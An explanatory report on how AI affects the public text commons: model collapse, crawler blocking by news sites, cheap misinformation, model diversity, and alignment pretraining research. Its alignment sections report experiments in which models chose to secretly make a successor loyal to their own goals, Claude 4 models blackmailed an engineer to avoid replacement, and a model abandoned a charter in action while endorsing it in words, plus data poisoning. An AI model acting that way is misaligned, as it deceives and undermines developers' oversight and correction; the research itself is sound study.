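| Half previous model's output, half new human data | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| The original human data and all earlier models' output | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| All human data so far, with a new batch each time | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

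Keeping the original data prevents collapse, but no later model does as well as the first. The existing commons can therefore keep models from getting much worse, but only a continuing supply of human data reduces the error. The example also assumes that average height never changes. If it did, the old measurements would become misleading.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. Some researchers mean a decline that continues until the model is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares a model's error with what the same amount of natural data would have achieved. The tenth model in the fourth row of the table has collapsed only in the second sense, with an error about fifteen times that of a model trained on ten batches of human data.

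Recent results do not all agree, even after accounting for differences in definitions. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists some studies in which a small proportion of synthetic data did serious harm, others in which collapse was reduced or avoided, and others in which careful use of synthetic data helped. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), even accumulating old and new data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

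There is more agreement that enough human data prevents collapse, but how much is enough remains uncertain. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that more is needed than earlier work implied and that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a generative model stayed stable when 90% of the data in each round was fresh and real. Neither result shows how much human text a large language model needs.

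Developers also have trouble telling how much of their text was written by humans. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the earlier studies it reviews describe collapse but offer no way to judge an unlabelled collection of text. Almost all text published before ChatGPT is safe to treat as human, and Common Crawl's archive keeps much of it available to small and large developers. Newer text is harder to sort. A licence with a newspaper helps because the publisher can say who wrote each article, but only some developers can afford one.

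### Which sites shut out AI crawlers

The human text that developers can still collect may also become less reliable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The average reputable site named 15.5 AI crawlers, and the average misinformation site fewer than one.

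The gap between reputable and misinformation sites in blocking AI crawlers has grown quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler. Half did so by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Popularity explains little of the difference, since ten of the 14 most visited misinformation sites that the researchers could reach did not restrict AI crawlers.

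By May 2025, about 52.5% of the reputable sites and 4.8% of the misinformation sites in the sample had barred GPTBot. If the crawler obeyed, misinformation sites would make up about 28% of the sites still open to it, up from 17% without any blocking. This estimate counts a large newspaper and a one-person blog equally, and the sample does not represent the web as a whole. Developers also filter what they collect, and outsiders cannot see the result.

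Some sites also refuse crawlers' requests directly, regardless of their robots.txt rules. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the names of two Anthropic crawlers and found that 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot, while 18.0% and 10.2% refused the other crawler. The gap between the two groups' robots.txt rules is therefore larger than the gap in actual access, at least for some crawlers.

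The effect of blocking on models' answers is unknown. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by the ratings company NewsGuard, in which 28% of responses from 11 leading models contained false information when testers prompted them with known false claims. The audit shows a reliability problem but does not link it to blocking.

Blocking probably harms small developers most, because those that respect the rules and cannot afford licences must train on the sites that remain open. Google is better placed. About 44% of the reputable sites barred Google-Extended, but they cannot block its search crawler without losing their place in its search results. As more reputable sites block AI crawlers, the largest firms may end up with a better mix of sources than their rivals, whether or not they help sustain those sources.

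### Cheap falsehoods and diverted readers

Blocking affects which existing content developers can reach, but AI may also change what people publish. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model producers who earn money from visits and can publish true or false content. False content costs only a fraction θ as much to produce. A fraction ω of readers can recognise it and ignore it, while the rest read both kinds. AI products and platforms take a fraction λ of readers' attention. If both groups of readers value new information equally, the false share of new content is

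P = 1 − [ωθ / ((1 − ω)(1 − θ))]^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how much extra reading time additional content attracts. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or more, nobody publishes falsehoods.

The table applies the paper's formulas to hypothetical cases in which 60% of readers can recognise falsehoods. It uses the values for σ and the shape of costs from the paper's illustrations, and holds the value and the basic cost of new information fixed.

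| | True content | False content | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes 20% of attention, and falsehoods cost 40% as much as truth | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| AI takes 40% of attention | 75 | 0 | 0% |
| Falsehoods cost 30% as much as truth | 72 | 102 | 59% |
| Both changes | 54 | 76 | 59% |

Diverting readers from publishers reduces true and false content in the same proportion, so the mix stays the same. The mix worsens when falsehoods become cheaper to produce, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect AI to cause, or harder to recognise, which they expect with less certainty. Returning readers to publishers, or paying publishers for the readers they lose, would therefore restore the quantity of reporting but would not reduce the false share unless the money went only to producers of true content.

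The loss can also lead to further loss. In the model, new information is harder to produce when there is little existing information to build on. A large enough fall in the stock can take it below a level from which it does not recover, even if the cause was temporary.

Li (2025), in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"*, objects that the model is not based on realistic numbers, so readers cannot tell how large the effects are or which matter most. The model also leaves out reputation, which could favour truthful outlets. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment in which greater concern about AI-made misinformation lowered trust in news overall but raised demand for the most trusted sources.

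Li and the two modellers agree that AI's mistakes now protect publishers to some extent, because people still check the sources. That protection weakens as AI answers become more accurate, so better models could reduce the supply of new reporting.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet discuss market structure only in a footnote. They expect a monopolist to limit how much attention it takes from publishers, because taking too much would end the supply of information. Competing AI firms might ignore this effect and cause the supply to collapse. They leave the question of which market structure is best to later research. Their reasoning resembles the argument that the sole owner of a fishery will avoid overfishing, and it has the same weakness, since a firm holds back only if it expects to keep its position. Their argument also covers only the diversion of readers from publishers. Even a cautious monopolist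 could do little about the falling cost of producing falsehoods while anyone can run an open-weight model.

### What training text says about AI

Web text also contains stories and arguments about AI, many of which describe machines that deceive people or seize power. If models learn from these how an AI is supposed to behave, the content of the commons could affect their alignment as well as their knowledge.

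In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four language models from scratch. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, before later training turns it into an assistant. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. For the third and fourth, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the data. AI systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

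The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For each of the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles, the researchers had written thousands of matching synthetic documents. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

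| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios without matching documents. The harm from negative text is much less clear. Negative text raised the rate by six points on the article scenarios and not at all on the others. A model choosing at random between the two options would score 50%, so the figures of 45% and 51% could partly reflect a small model's confusion. The fall to 31% after filtering is better evidence that ordinary web text has some influence.

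The positive documents slightly reduced general ability, lowering average scores on seven tests by two to four percentage points. Adding them only in the last tenth of this stage gave most of the benefit.

### How much survives later training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same later training, which included conversations and examples of safe behaviour. When the test prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action in 34% of article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model given positive documents. The model given negative documents also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to teach a model what to avoid in later training, so a web full of negative stories about AI would not necessarily produce a worse assistant.

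This later training may have only a shallow effect. In a forum post about the same work, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers report that further, harmless training moved the models back towards their earlier rates of misalignment.

Results from larger models conflict. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, with separate versions for good and bad behaviour. Both versions then received training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, but no safety training. They still differed in the expected direction on the original scenarios, though by less. On more realistic conversations, both usually did as well as or better than a model trained on neither set. Tests of the models acting as agents showed no significant difference.

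Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report a more lasting effect in *Teaching Claude Why*. They studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being replaced. The safety training for those models had consisted almost entirely of chat, without the tools that agents use. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

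They then trained models on AI-written stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Training on a large set of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's experiment used different documents and no safety training, which may explain why its results differed.

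*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily later examples can undo such an effect. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents described an AI that followed a fair charter even when it cost more. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest option led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, this model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

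These experiments suggest that the commons affects alignment mainly where later training leaves gaps, and a developer can often outweigh that influence with a small amount of its own text. Nobody has tested whether the gradual loss of human writing would change a model's behaviour in the same way as adding or removing text about AI.

Other researchers have found that a small number of planted documents can alter a model. Volunteers who remove vandalism and spam from open sites catch some harmful material before crawlers collect it. A site that loses its editors probably loses some of this protection, so upkeep would affect security as well as quality. Nobody has measured how much harmful material the editors catch.

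### One dominant model or several

If most people who use AI to write use the same model, their writing may become more alike, and later models will train on it. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) cites nine studies in which access to AI tools led to less varied work in fields including peer review, writing and digital art. Raghavan also asks whether competition has the opposite effect.

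In a simple case, two writers choose between a topic worth 3 and a topic worth 2, and they split the value if they choose the same one. A lone writer would always take the better topic. Two writers who use the same model and behave alike choose it only 80% of the time, because the other topic is less crowded. Their combined payoff would be highest if each chose it 60% of the time, so competition increases variety, but by less than would be best for them. Raghavan proves that this pattern holds for any number of writers and topics, provided that work loses value when others produce something similar.

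A second model could add more variety than a second writer. In the same example, the two writers produce an average total of 3.6 if they share a model. If one writer uses a model that favours the other topic, the total rises to 5, and neither would gain by switching models.

Raghavan tested the idea with six small language models playing a word game. Players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and they score more for answers others do not give. Changing the prompt affected the answers much less than changing the model did. Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time when playing alone, against 68% for Phi-3.5. With enough players, Phi-3.5 scored higher because it could produce a wider range of correct answers. A developer could therefore profit from a model that looks weaker on standard tests but gives good answers that other models do not.

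This is fairly good evidence that using several models makes text more varied. It is weaker evidence about concentration among developers, since the competitors in the experiment are AI users, not developers. Users have a reason to choose an unusual model only if originality benefits them. Raghavan gives the counterexample of teachers, who lose nothing if their homework problems resemble those of other teachers.

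Variety also doesn't mean that models make different mistakes. The height example shows when having several developers would help. Suppose four developers each train on the combined output of all four, with no new human data. If each collects its own sample at every stage, their random errors partly cancel out, and each model's expected error in the tenth generation is 3.25, compared with 10 for a single developer. If all four use the same sample, they make the same errors, and the figure is again 10.

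AI developers are only partly independent of one another. They buy different private data but start from much the same public text, and distillation makes their models more alike. In Raghavan's tests, the two models from Meta gave the most similar answers, which suggests that a shared origin matters. A market with four developers all training on the same crawl could be almost as exposed to shared errors as a monopoly.

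Competition may also encourage haste, because a rival may release its product while a developer is still checking where data came from, removing unreliable pages and testing its model's behaviour. It may lead developers to neglect the sources that later models depend on, as Dai and colleagues suggest in their work on the curse of precision. These arguments are theoretical, however, and none of the alignment experiments varied how much competition a developer faced.

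The evidence from what developers publish is mixed. Tice and colleagues released their synthetic documents, and OpenAI trained on some of them. Anthropic described its methods in enough detail for rivals to learn from them. But Baines and colleagues think that leading developers probably keep more effective methods private. Documents about well-behaved AI are easy to share and cheap to produce, so they should suffer less from free-riding than an encyclopaedia does.

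Concentration would matter more if the dominant developer made a mistake. If its documents or training examples taught its model a subtly wrong motive, the error would reach most users at once. The model might still give the right answers in conversation, as Baines and colleagues' model did. With several developers, outsiders could at least notice that one model behaved differently from the rest.

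### What other data can replace

A developer might answer that it no longer needs the commons because it can hire experts, generate synthetic text, and let models practise on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The argument is strong for mathematics and much of programming. Synthetic data causes trouble in the collapse experiments because models' errors pass into the next training set, and a checker removes many of those errors. If a model gets 60 of 100 sums right and a computer discards the other 40, the next model trains only on correct sums. The checker adds information that the first model did not have, much as new human data would.

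The replacement is incomplete even in programming. A computer can test whether code runs, but people still have to report when a new software library fails in an unusual setup. Now that people ask far fewer questions on Stack Overflow, more of these reports stay in private conversations with chatbots.

Developers can hire experts to write lasting explanations in medicine or law, and may prefer these to forum posts of uncertain quality. Hiring experts is a less practical way to replace news, because news goes out of date. Keeping 100 useful articles current takes two new ones a year if 2% become outdated annually, but 90 if 90% do. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet make the same point about any subject that keeps changing unpredictably. A model cannot work out from older text how a council voted last night, and there is nothing to check its answer against until somebody reports the vote.

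Li distinguishes news from research on similar grounds. Most news depends on readers' attention for revenue, so AI products that divert readers cut its funding directly. Patents, licences, subscriptions and grants fund much of science, so it is less exposed. That difference could shrink if people relied on AI systems for access to research instead of journals and databases.

Local knowledge is even harder to replace. Like the village dialect in the earlier example, it is rare in the training text, so it is among the first things to disappear when models train on each other's output. It also seems to have few buyers, since local newspapers are nearly absent from the licensing market. Competition between developers would not necessarily help, because a developer would lose very few customers if its model knew little about one small town.

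Kutasov and colleagues' results show that AI-written documents can partly replace human text in teaching models values. In another experiment, they trained a model on conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour in their tests as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the writing also mattered, since the misbehaviour rate was about 19 times as high when they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

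But the constitution describes what one company wants. Public writing also contains disagreements about what is right and people's reasons for changing their minds. Raghavan cites research linking the later stages of training to a narrower range of answers than the original text would support. Synthetic documents written to fit a single constitution would probably narrow the range further, and the developer would need new human writing to learn which views its model had lost.
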